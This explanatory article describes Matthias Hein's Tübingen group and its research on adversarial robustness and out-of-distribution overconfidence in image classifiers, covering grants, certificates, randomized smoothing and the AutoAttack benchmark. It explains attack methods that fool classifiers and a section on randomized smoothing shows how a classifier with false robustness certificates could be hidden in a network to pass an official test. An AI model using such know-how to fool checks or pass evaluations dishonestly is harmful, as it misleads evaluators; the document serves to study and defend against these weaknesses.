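# Matthias Hein's machine learning group in Tübingen and its research on adversarial robustness

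## The group, its funding and the terms its work relies on

Matthias Hein is a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where he leads a research group that studies the reliability of classifiers, programs that sort images or other inputs into categories. The group works mainly on two failures. In the first, a classifier that labels a photograph correctly mislabels it after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it withstands such changes. In the second, a classifier places an image in one of its categories with near-total certainty when the image belongs to none of them. For example, a model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label a chest X-ray as a dog.

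Researchers have studied adversarial examples in deep networks since about 2013, and many of the defences published since then turned out not to work. Measuring robustness therefore became a research problem of its own. The group's best-known contributions to it are AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks for testing a defence, and RobustBench, a public ranking of models that the group helps to maintain. The group says on its University of Tübingen page that its mission is to create "truly trustworthy machine learning techniques". It means that a technique should be robust, should specify the domain in which it applies and how uncertain it is there, and should produce decisions that people can interpret.

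### From Saarland to Tübingen

Hein studied physics in Tübingen, took his doctorate in computer science at TU Darmstadt and worked from 2002 to 2007 in Bernhard Schölkopf's group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. He later taught mathematics and computer science at Saarland University. The University of Tübingen announced his return on 6 June 2018 in *Cyber Valley* (2018), a press release named after the research partnership between government, industry and science in Baden-Württemberg. The engineering company Bosch endowed his chair with 5.5 million euros over ten years. According to the release, he taught at Saarland from 2011, but he was leading a group before then, because the alumni list at the University of Tübingen includes a researcher who left the group in 2009.

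Hein's early work was more mathematical. He and his co-authors studied graph Laplacians (matrices that encode which data points are neighbours), spectral clustering (which uses the eigenvectors of such matrices to sort the points into groups), and nonlinear versions of the eigenvector problem. They also studied the loss surfaces of deep networks to understand when training can get stuck in a poor solution. In 2018 the University of Tübingen presented him as a researcher on "reliable and comprehensible learning processes", using the example of a lending system that favours men over women, and did not mention adversarial robustness. By 2019 much of the group's work dealt with adversarial robustness, as the paper titles on its news page show.

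Some former members worked repeatedly on the group's robustness research or have taken it into AI safety. Francesco Croce, who wrote the AutoAttack paper with Hein, left in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland. Alexander Meinke, who worked with Hein on classifiers with provably low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, left the same year for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. David Stutz, whom Hein and Bernt Schiele supervised jointly, went to DeepMind in 2022.

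Maksym Andriushchenko was a master's student with Hein and co-authored Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's components. He completed his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne in 2024 and moved to Tübingen in September 2025, to a different institution from Hein's. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*, he is building a group on AI safety and alignment there with a one-million-dollar grant. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is an American grant-maker that had earlier funded Hein.

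### The grants

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of 300,000 dollars over three years to the University of Tübingen for Hein's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey investigated the grant, which is part of the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It averages 100,000 dollars a year, much less than the Bosch endowment's average of 550,000 euros a year.

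Two other Tübingen researchers, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, received money from the same programme. Open Philanthropy recommended 590,000 dollars over three years for Brendel's early-career research on robustness, with Olsson and Nick Beckstead as investigators. Another 575,000 dollars went to research on adversarial robustness under Bethge. Brendel had started at Tübingen as a postdoctoral researcher in Bethge's group. The three grants total 1,465,000 dollars, and Hein's is about a fifth of that. In size and purpose, Hein's grant looks most like Open Philanthropy's grant of 330,000 dollars over three years to UC Berkeley for David Wagner's work on adversarial robustness, which Olsson and Dewey also investigated.

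It is harder to say what Hein's grant paid for. A third-party listing dates it to February 2021. If that is right, the grant cannot have paid for the creation of the group's two best-known products, because AutoAttack appeared in March 2020 and the first version of RobustBench in October 2020. It may have paid for later work on either, but Open Philanthropy describes a line of research and does not tie the money to a particular paper or tool. The group also had other funding in those years. The University of Tübingen's *Auf dem Weg zu einer überall verlässlichen Klassifizierung* describes a project of Hein's, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG) from June 2021 to June 2024, that also covers adversarial robustness. The Carl Zeiss Foundation supports work on certifying machine learning systems in healthcare. A robustness paper from 2022 could draw on any of these sources, so it would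 be a mistake to credit all the group's output after 2021 to the 300,000-dollar grant.

A newer project by Hein and Jonas Geiping, who leads a group on safety and efficiency in machine learning at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, moves away from single images. It is supported by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Matthias Hein*, the project studies why an AI system becomes less safe the longer it runs. Most of the definitions below concern one input and one decision, but a system that acts for hours makes many decisions, each of which affects its next input. A guarantee for a single step does not automatically extend to the whole sequence.

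### Threat models and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each image in the widely used CIFAR-10 test set has 32 by 32 pixels, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly.

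Robustness also requires a threat model, an exact statement of what an attacker may do. Without one, the question of whether a classifier is robust has no sensible answer, since an attacker who may change anything can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The usual threat model allows any input in an l_p ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, where p specifies how distance is measured. The table gives one commonly used limit for each of three distances, converted to the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file.

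| Distance and limit | What it limits | Change if the attacker alters one value only | Change if the attacker alters all 3,072 values equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 8/255 | the largest change to any value | 8 steps | 8 steps each |
| l_2, 0.5 | the Euclidean length of the change | about 127 steps | about 2.3 steps each |
| l_1, 12 | the sum of the absolute changes | all 255 steps | about 1 step each |

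An l_infinity attacker can spread a faint pattern over the whole image but cannot make any one pixel stand out. An l_1 attacker can change a few pixels completely if it leaves the rest almost untouched. None of the three balls contains another, so a model that withstands every change in one may fail in another. A robustness figure therefore means little without the ball and limit it refers to.

These balls are convenient because, at small limits, a person would still give every image in the ball the same label, and because they are simple enough for proofs. But they leave out many of the ways a picture can change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values by large amounts and takes it well outside all three balls, although nobody would call it a different picture.

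Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration the threat model allows. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on input $x$, $y_i$ for the correct class of the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs, and $B(x_i)$ for the set of allowed alterations of that input. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{for all } x' \in B(x_i) \,\}.$$

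The unaltered input always belongs to $B(x_i)$, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the classifier must be correct on every image in each set, and each set holds far too many images to try one by one. For networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero), deciding whether a set contains a misclassified image is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every such network. In practice, researchers bound robust accuracy from above by searching for failures and from below by proving that particular inputs have none.

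### Attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

Most searches use the gradient of the loss, a number used in training that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how fast. An attacker takes a step in that direction, moves the result back to the nearest allowed image if it has left the ball, and repeats, often for a hundred steps or more. This procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a white-box attack because it uses the model's internals. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, for example by trying random changes and keeping those that bring the model closer to an error. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence.

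The same search can also serve the defender. In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on each batch of training images and trains the model on the altered versions with their correct labels. With $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters and $L$ for the loss, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

Here $f_\theta$ stands for the model's class probabilities, not just its final answer. The developer solves the outer minimization against an attacker who solves the inner maximization. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, and the method usually lowers accuracy on clean images. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack only approximates the inner maximum.

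The term has since spread to chatbots and other general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update whose writing group included Andriushchenko, uses it for creating attacks that try to elicit harmful behaviour and then training the model to refuse. The method is much the same, but it has no set $B$, because nobody can list every prompt that an attacker might write. The success rates in that field therefore describe particular attackers with a particular number of tries and, unlike robust accuracy, are not based on an exact worst case.

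Gradient masking makes attacks an unreliable measure of robustness. Suppose a developer adds a first step that rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to the input now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. It stays where it started and finds no adversarial examples. Larger changes within the ball can still push values over a rounding threshold and change the model's answer, so the model may be nearly as fragile as before. A defence can have this property by accident, and its inventors may sincerely believe they have made the model robust.

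### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds allowed alterations that change its answer on 40 of those 90. Anyone can confirm these 40 failures by running the model on the altered images. The model may be robust on the remaining 50, or the attack may have missed alterations that would change its answer. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, here 50%.

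A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed alteration changes the model's decision on a given input. One simple kind uses the winning class's lead in score. If that class is 2 points ahead of every other, and a proof shows that no such lead shrinks by more than 4 points per unit of distance, the decision stays the same for any input less than 0.5 away. If certificates cover 30 correctly classified images out of 100 tested, robust accuracy is at least 30%. An image without a certificate may still be robust, since the 4-point limit could be an overestimate and the true safe distance much longer.

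Robust accuracy on these 100 images therefore lies between 30% and 50%, with 20 images undecided. A better attack may lower the upper bound, and a better proof may raise the lower bound. The bounds cannot cross unless there is an error in the proof or the code, because no image can have both a valid certificate and a working adversarial example under the same threat model. Applying the bounds to new images from the same source adds sampling error, with a standard error of about five percentage points for a share near one half.

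A weak certificate gives a low lower bound, which reflects badly on its inventor but misleads nobody. A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, because it gives a high upper bound. In the example, an attack that does nothing would give an upper bound of 90%, which is true but useless. A developer who wants a defence to look good has little reason to search for a stronger attack.

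Defences have often appeared robust only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a paper from Brendel's group, proposes testing an attack on a slightly modified version of the defended network, in which every input is certain to have an adversarial example. If the attack finds none there, it is too weak to support any conclusion about the original network. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed this check, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed. Thirteen defences are a small sample, and passing does not prove that an attack is strong enough, but the result is good reason to distrust a robust accuracy that rests only on the inventors' own attack.

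### Inputs from outside the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that belongs to none of the classes or sources the model was trained on, like the X-ray shown to the model for cats and dogs. Accuracy does not apply because every available answer is wrong. Instead, the model should have low confidence, so that the system can hand the case to a person.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem separately from adversarial examples. Hein's description of the DFG project *Towards everywhere reliable classification* calls the separation artificial and the two problems "inherently linked to each other". For example, an attacker can take an OOD image on which the model is rightly unsure and alter it slightly to make the model confident, so a detector that works on unaltered OOD images may be useless against an attacker.

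The relevant quantity is then the highest confidence the model reaches anywhere in the ball around the OOD image. Attacks now give a lower bound on this quantity, and certificates give an upper bound. An attack that reaches a confidence of 95% proves that the maximum is at least 95%. If a certificate proves an upper bound of 30%, no alteration within the threat model can make the classifier more confident than that.

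## What the group has proved about robustness and overconfidence

The group's first proof about robustness came when Hein was still at Saarland University. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derived a distance around a given input within which no alteration can change the classifier's decision. This guarantee also holds against attacks that have not been invented yet. The group later extended the idea to other models, and then from guarantees on the classifier's decision to guarantees on its confidence.

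### A safe distance around one input

The bound divides the winning class's lead in score by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby. Write $c$ for the class with the highest score at $x$ and $m_j(x)$ for its lead over class $j$. Let $L_j(R)$ be the largest $q$-norm that the gradient of $m_j$ reaches anywhere in the l_p ball of radius $R$ around $x$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. If the scores are continuously differentiable, the decision remains $c$ for every alteration $\delta$ with

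$$\|\delta\|_p \le \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j(R)}\right\}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the lead at the altered input equals the lead at $x$ plus its total change along the straight line between them. Hölder's inequality limits that change to the length of the line times the lead's largest gradient on it.

The radius $R$ appears because the rate only has to hold near $x$. Suppose a lead of 2 points can shrink by at most 2 points per unit of distance within 0.3 of $x$, by 4 within 0.5 and by 8 within 1. The first rate gives a quotient of 1 but holds only up to 0.3, so it guarantees only 0.3. The second guarantees 0.5, and the third 0.25, so the second is the best. A single rate for all inputs would be easier to compute but would give weaker guarantees, because a good classifier must change its scores steeply somewhere between two classes, and a global rate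 applies that steepness everywhere. On CIFAR-10, Hein and Andriushchenko found that the global rate guaranteed on average only 13 to 24% of the distance that the local rate did, depending on how they had trained the network.

For a linear classifier the bound is exact. More complicated classifiers require bounding the gradients over a whole ball, which in 2017 the two authors could do only for kernel methods (which score an input by its similarity to training examples) and networks with one hidden layer. They also proposed a training penalty that keeps the gradients of different classes close together. On a 32-layer network trained with the penalty, their attack needed changes two to three times as large, but they had no certificate for a network that deep. They called tight lower bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

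### Linear pieces, all l_p norms and decision trees

One approach to deeper networks uses the way a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces with flat sides. Within each piece, the same units output zero, so every class score is a linear function plus a constant. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses this to certify an input by its distance to the edge of its piece and to the decision boundary, and adds a training penalty that encourages both distances to grow.

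Croce and Hein extended the method to every l_p norm with $p \ge 1$ in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), and describe theirs as the first to give guarantees for all of them. It is enough to certify an l_1 ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ and an l_infinity ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$. Within one linear piece, the inputs that receive the same class form a convex set, so if both balls lie in that set, their convex hull (the two balls and everything between them) does too. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reproduces the resulting l_p radius:

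$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ and $q$ is as before. Take the usual attack limits for CIFAR-10, 12 for l_1 and 8/255 for l_infinity. The two balls by themselves contain every l_2 change up to a length of about 0.22, while their convex hull contains every change up to about 0.61. A network with both certificates would get the usual l_2 limit of 0.5 for free, though certifying radii of 12 and 8/255 in the first place is very hard.

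Andriushchenko and Hein's *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows that the worst-case score of boosted decision stumps can be computed exactly. A stump compares one input value with a threshold and adds one of two numbers to the score. An l_infinity attacker may change each value independently, so the worst total is the sum of the worst cases for the individual values, each of which can be found by checking a few thresholds. The upper and lower bounds therefore coincide. This method is not exact for deeper trees, because the attacker may need the same pixel to be bright for one tree and dark for another. Adding up the trees' separate worst cases still gives a valid but pessimistic certificate.

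### Why ReLU networks become confident far from their training data

The linear pieces of a ReLU network help with certificates near an image, but they also lead to overconfidence far away from it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in almost every direction, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin.

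As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $t$, the point $tx$ moves along a ray. The pieces are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many pieces, the ray eventually stays in one. There, the score of class $k$ is $t\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ eventually has the highest score, and its lead over the others grows linearly with $t$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so as this lead grows without limit, the confidence tends to 1.

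If there are two classes and one's score exceeds the other's by $0.5t$ at distance $t$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.5t})$. That is 73% at $t=2$ and 99.3% at $t=10$, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out. If the constant is 10, the confidence reaches 99.3% at $t=100$.

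The theorem covers networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, including those with convolutional and residual layers and with max or average pooling. It also requires that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ on any piece. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. "Almost every direction" excludes only directions where classes tie for the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$, and a random direction has zero probability of being one of these.

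A more serious restriction is that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, which puts most pixels far outside the permitted range. When they moved the pixels back into the range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. This experimental result does not follow from the theorem, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to inputs outside the permitted range.

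They also tried to reduce the problem through training. Their method, ACET, is a form of adversarial training that targets confidence instead of the label. An attack searches near a noise image for the input that gets the most confident prediction, and training then lowers that confidence. On adversarially altered noise, it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 100% to 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes, without raising the test error. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, mean confidence was 76.4% with and without ACET. The trained model is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies to it.

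### Putting a ceiling on confidence

To escape the theorem one has to change the architecture. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, did so with a method called CCU, which combines an ordinary classifier with two estimates of how common an input is. One estimate, $\hat p(x|i)$, is fitted to the training images, and the other, $\hat p(x|o)$, to a broad collection of unrelated pictures. With $M$ classes, the probability of class $y$ becomes

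$$\hat p(y|x)=\frac{\hat p(y|x,i)\,\hat p(x|i)+\frac1M\,\hat p(x|o)}{\hat p(x|i)+\hat p(x|o)},$$

where $\hat p(y|x,i)$ is the ordinary classifier's answer. Both estimates are sums of bell-shaped Gaussian curves, and training keeps every curve for the unrelated pictures wider than every curve for the training images. Wide curves fall off more slowly. Far from the data the second estimate therefore dominates, and every class ends up with a probability close to $1/M$. The theorem gives an explicit distance at which this happens, and a corollary limits the confidence over a whole ball around any given input.

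For each of 200 images of pure noise, Meinke and Hein computed the largest surrounding ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% for ten classes. They then attacked other models inside the same balls. Every attack on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network found an input on which the network was more confident than on a typical real test image. Every attack also succeeded against outlier exposure, a leading method that trains for low confidence on unrelated pictures. The comparison favours CCU because the balls were chosen to fit its guarantee, but it shows that a model can have low confidence on a noise image and high confidence on images close to it. CCU raised the test error from 5.6 to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3 to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

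Noise is the easy case, however. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) showed that CCU's guarantees against an l_infinity attacker are vacuous around real photographs of things outside the training classes. The paper's method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range that each pixel value may take and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges for the final scores give an upper bound on the confidence, and training lowers that bound on millions of unrelated pictures. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 model trained this way is guaranteed to have confidence below 22.7% if no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. A model trained with outlier exposure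 becomes overconfident under the same attacker.

To summarise such results over a whole test set, the group uses the AUC, the probability that a random image from the model's own task gets a higher confidence than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed AUC replaces each OOD image's confidence with its proven upper bound, while the adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence an attack can find. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, GOOD achieved a guaranteed AUC of at least 97% against all four OOD test sets in the main comparison, with an accuracy of 96.3%. CIFAR-10 was much harder, and with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the authors' preferred version had a guaranteed AUC of 42.3%. That is worse than guessing, but it assumes that an attacker alters every OOD image. The adversarial AUC of outlier exposure was only 11.0%. Stronger attacks cannot reverse this ranking, because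 42.3% is a proven minimum for GOOD and they could only lower the figure for outlier exposure.

The difficulty was partly that some of the supposedly unrelated training pictures showed CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of unrelated pictures in each batch that were easiest to certify. The group later built its NINCO test set to avoid this kind of contamination.

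GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%, the same as a normally trained network of the same design. The group reasonably counts this as almost no loss, especially since interval bounds for ordinary adversarial robustness had left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 71.2%. But GOOD had to use a fairly shallow network, because interval bounds treat the units of a layer as if they could all take their extreme values at once, which makes the bounds very loose in deep networks. Standard deeper networks reached about 95%.

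Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed this cost by dividing the work between two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small discriminator estimates the probability $\hat p(i|x)$ that an image belongs to the task at all, and a standard deep classifier chooses the class. With $K$ classes, the combined model is

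$$\hat p(y|x)=\hat p(y|x,i)\,\hat p(i|x)+\tfrac1K\bigl(1-\hat p(i|x)\bigr).$$

Only the discriminator needs a certificate, because even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the combined confidence cannot exceed $\frac{K-1}{K}\hat p(i|x)+\frac1K$. For example, with ten classes and a proof that $\hat p(i|x)$ stays below 0.2 throughout the ball, the combined confidence stays below 28%.

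ProoD also avoids the overconfidence described by the theorem, because all weights in the last layer of its discriminator are constrained to be negative. The ReLU units that feed this layer cannot output negative numbers, and along a ray their outputs eventually either stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, the negative weights drive the discriminator's score towards minus infinity, so $\hat p(i|x)$ tends to 0 and the confidence to $1/K$. The proof assumes this growth, which occurred in every case the authors checked.

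On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 94.99%, against 95.01% for a normally trained network. Its guaranteed AUC was 53.3% with SVHN as the OOD set. On larger images of nine types of animals, the guaranteed AUC was between 53 and 67%, but on CIFAR-100 it was only 9 to 23%. Attacks lowered the AUC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guarantee on every test set, so the low figures reflect a real weakness of the model, and better proofs would hardly raise them.

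ProoD needs a suitable collection of unrelated pictures for training, and it does nothing to protect the labels of images that belong to the task. "Almost for free" is a fair description of its effect on accuracy, but the guarantee covers average ranking, not the errors of a deployed detector, which matter more in practice. A deployed detector needs a cut-off, and Meinke and colleagues report that with one that accepts 95% of legitimate images, no method at the time, including theirs, could prove anything useful about the share of altered OOD images that would also be accepted.

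Researchers outside the group later took a different route. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies l_2 balls around OOD images for any architecture, without additional training. It builds on randomized smoothing, a technique that also certifies ordinary classifications and in which the group had found a flaw.

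### Small radii and rounding errors

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, usually 100,000, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class would get at least a share $p$ of the votes, the majority decision cannot change within an l_2 distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since $p$ is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, by convention at most 0.1%. In 2022 randomized smoothing was the only kind of certification that scaled to ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in a thousand classes.

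The certified distances are still short. The table gives the share of 500 CIFAR-10 test images that a smoothed network classified correctly with a certified l_2 radius of at least the stated value. Voráček and Hein (2022) measured these shares in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
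| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 11.2% |

Within a radius of 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all values can shift each one by fewer than five brightness steps, and even at that radius, at best only about a third of the images could be certified. More noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The guarantees of GOOD and ProoD on CIFAR-10 cover similarly small changes, since 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps per value.

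Voráček and Hein showed that smoothing can produce false certificates. The mathematics of smoothing assumes exact numbers, but a computer rounds after every addition. Their simplest counterexample is a classifier that takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result is exactly the original number and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the answer would always be 1. On a computer, noisy copies of 210/255 almost always pass this test, but noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. With $\sigma=0.5$, smoothing certifies that the smoothed answer is 1 everywhere within 1.26 of 210/255. That range includes 0, which is 0.82 away and where the smoothed answer is 0. The paper's acknowledgements thank Open Philanthropy, so Hein's grant plausibly helped to fund it.

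Smoothing works because noisy copies of two neighbouring images are hard to tell apart. But after rounding, the last digits of a noisy value contain traces of the original value, and an image has thousands of values in which to look for them. Voráček and Hein used these traces to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a certified robust accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images. The certificates are false, because every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could hide such a classifier inside a normal network to pass an official test on known images, much as car makers detected emissions tests in the diesel scandal. For the ordinary networks they examined, they found no substantial difference between the old certificates and correct ones.

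Rounding also affects other certificates, but for interval bounds there are established ways to account for the error at each step. Smoothing had no such method, because it assumes nothing about the classifier, so even a tiny rounding error could change the answer. Voráček and Hein solve this by producing the noisy image without rounded arithmetic. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so they restrict the noisy values to whole numbers too, within a somewhat wider range. They compute the probability of each whole number to as many digits as necessary and draw the noisy values according to these probabilities, using random integers equivalent to fair coin tosses.

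If the program draws the noise once and reuses it for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Drawing fresh noise for each image takes 31.7 seconds. The certified shares in the table come from the repaired method and are all within 0.4 percentage points of the old ones. For the one-number counterexample, the repaired method certifies a radius of 0.6, which is less than the distance to the point where the answer changes.

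## What attacks show: AutoAttack, RobustBench and tests built for one defence

At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the most robust classifiers have no certificates, so researchers estimate their robust accuracy with attacks, which give only upper bounds. Until 2020, most papers relied on projected gradient descent (PGD) or a weaker attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its step size and loss function, and built AutoAttack to fix both.

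### Why projected gradient descent overstated robustness

PGD usually moves by the same distance at every step. If the steps are too long, it keeps jumping past the best point, and if they are too short, it stays near its starting point. The right length differs from model to model, and the user has to guess it. Extra steps hardly make up for a bad guess. In runs of 1,000 steps, the loss usually levelled off early at a mediocre value.

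Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the total number of steps. Its first step size is $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found has not increased since. After halving, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, so the search shifts from exploring the ball to refining its best candidate.

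The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. With $z_i$ for the score of class $i$, its gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla z_i.$$

Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Then $p_y$ is about 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to about $e^{-200}$ or less. In single-precision arithmetic, the computer rounds them to zero and $p_y$ to one. The whole gradient then vanishes and PGD cannot move, so the scale of the scores alone can cause gradient masking.

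Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, named after the logits, another word for the scores. With $h$ for the highest score, $t$ for the third-highest and $w$ for the highest score of any wrong class, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{h-t}.$$

For the scores 5, 3 and 1 this gives $(3-5)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is also $-0.5$. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise the score of one particular wrong class above that of the correct class, and runs it for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

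The new loss strengthened the attack more than the new step sizes did. On 43 models trained against l_infinity attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%. The choice of loss made a much larger difference for some models. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%.

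### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB and then Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images the previous ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust if it survives all four. The settings are the same for every model, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the closest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within the ball. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on that surface, while staying close to the original image. For a linear classifier, the distance to the surface is the correct class's lead in score over the target class, divided by the norm of the lead's gradient. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate uses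 the same quotient. Multiplying all scores by 100 does not change this distance, because the lead and its gradient grow by the same factor.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's scores. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. AutoAttack gives it up to 5,000 tries per image. Since it uses no gradients, it can succeed where gradient masking stops the other three attacks in AutoAttack. Against one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone reduced the robust accuracy to 20.44%.

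The group has also built attacks that change images in ways the original AutoAttack did not cover. l_1-APGD adapts Auto-PGD to the l_1 ball by projecting each step onto the part of the ball that contains valid images. Sparse-RS uses random search to find changes to a few pixels, or to a small patch, that make a classifier fail.

### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the other model, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

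AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had established adversarial training as the standard defence, only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. It lowered that of a network by Pang and colleagues from 31.4% to 0%. An evaluator who used only Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss would have measured 89.48% for Pang's network and thought it the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the test.

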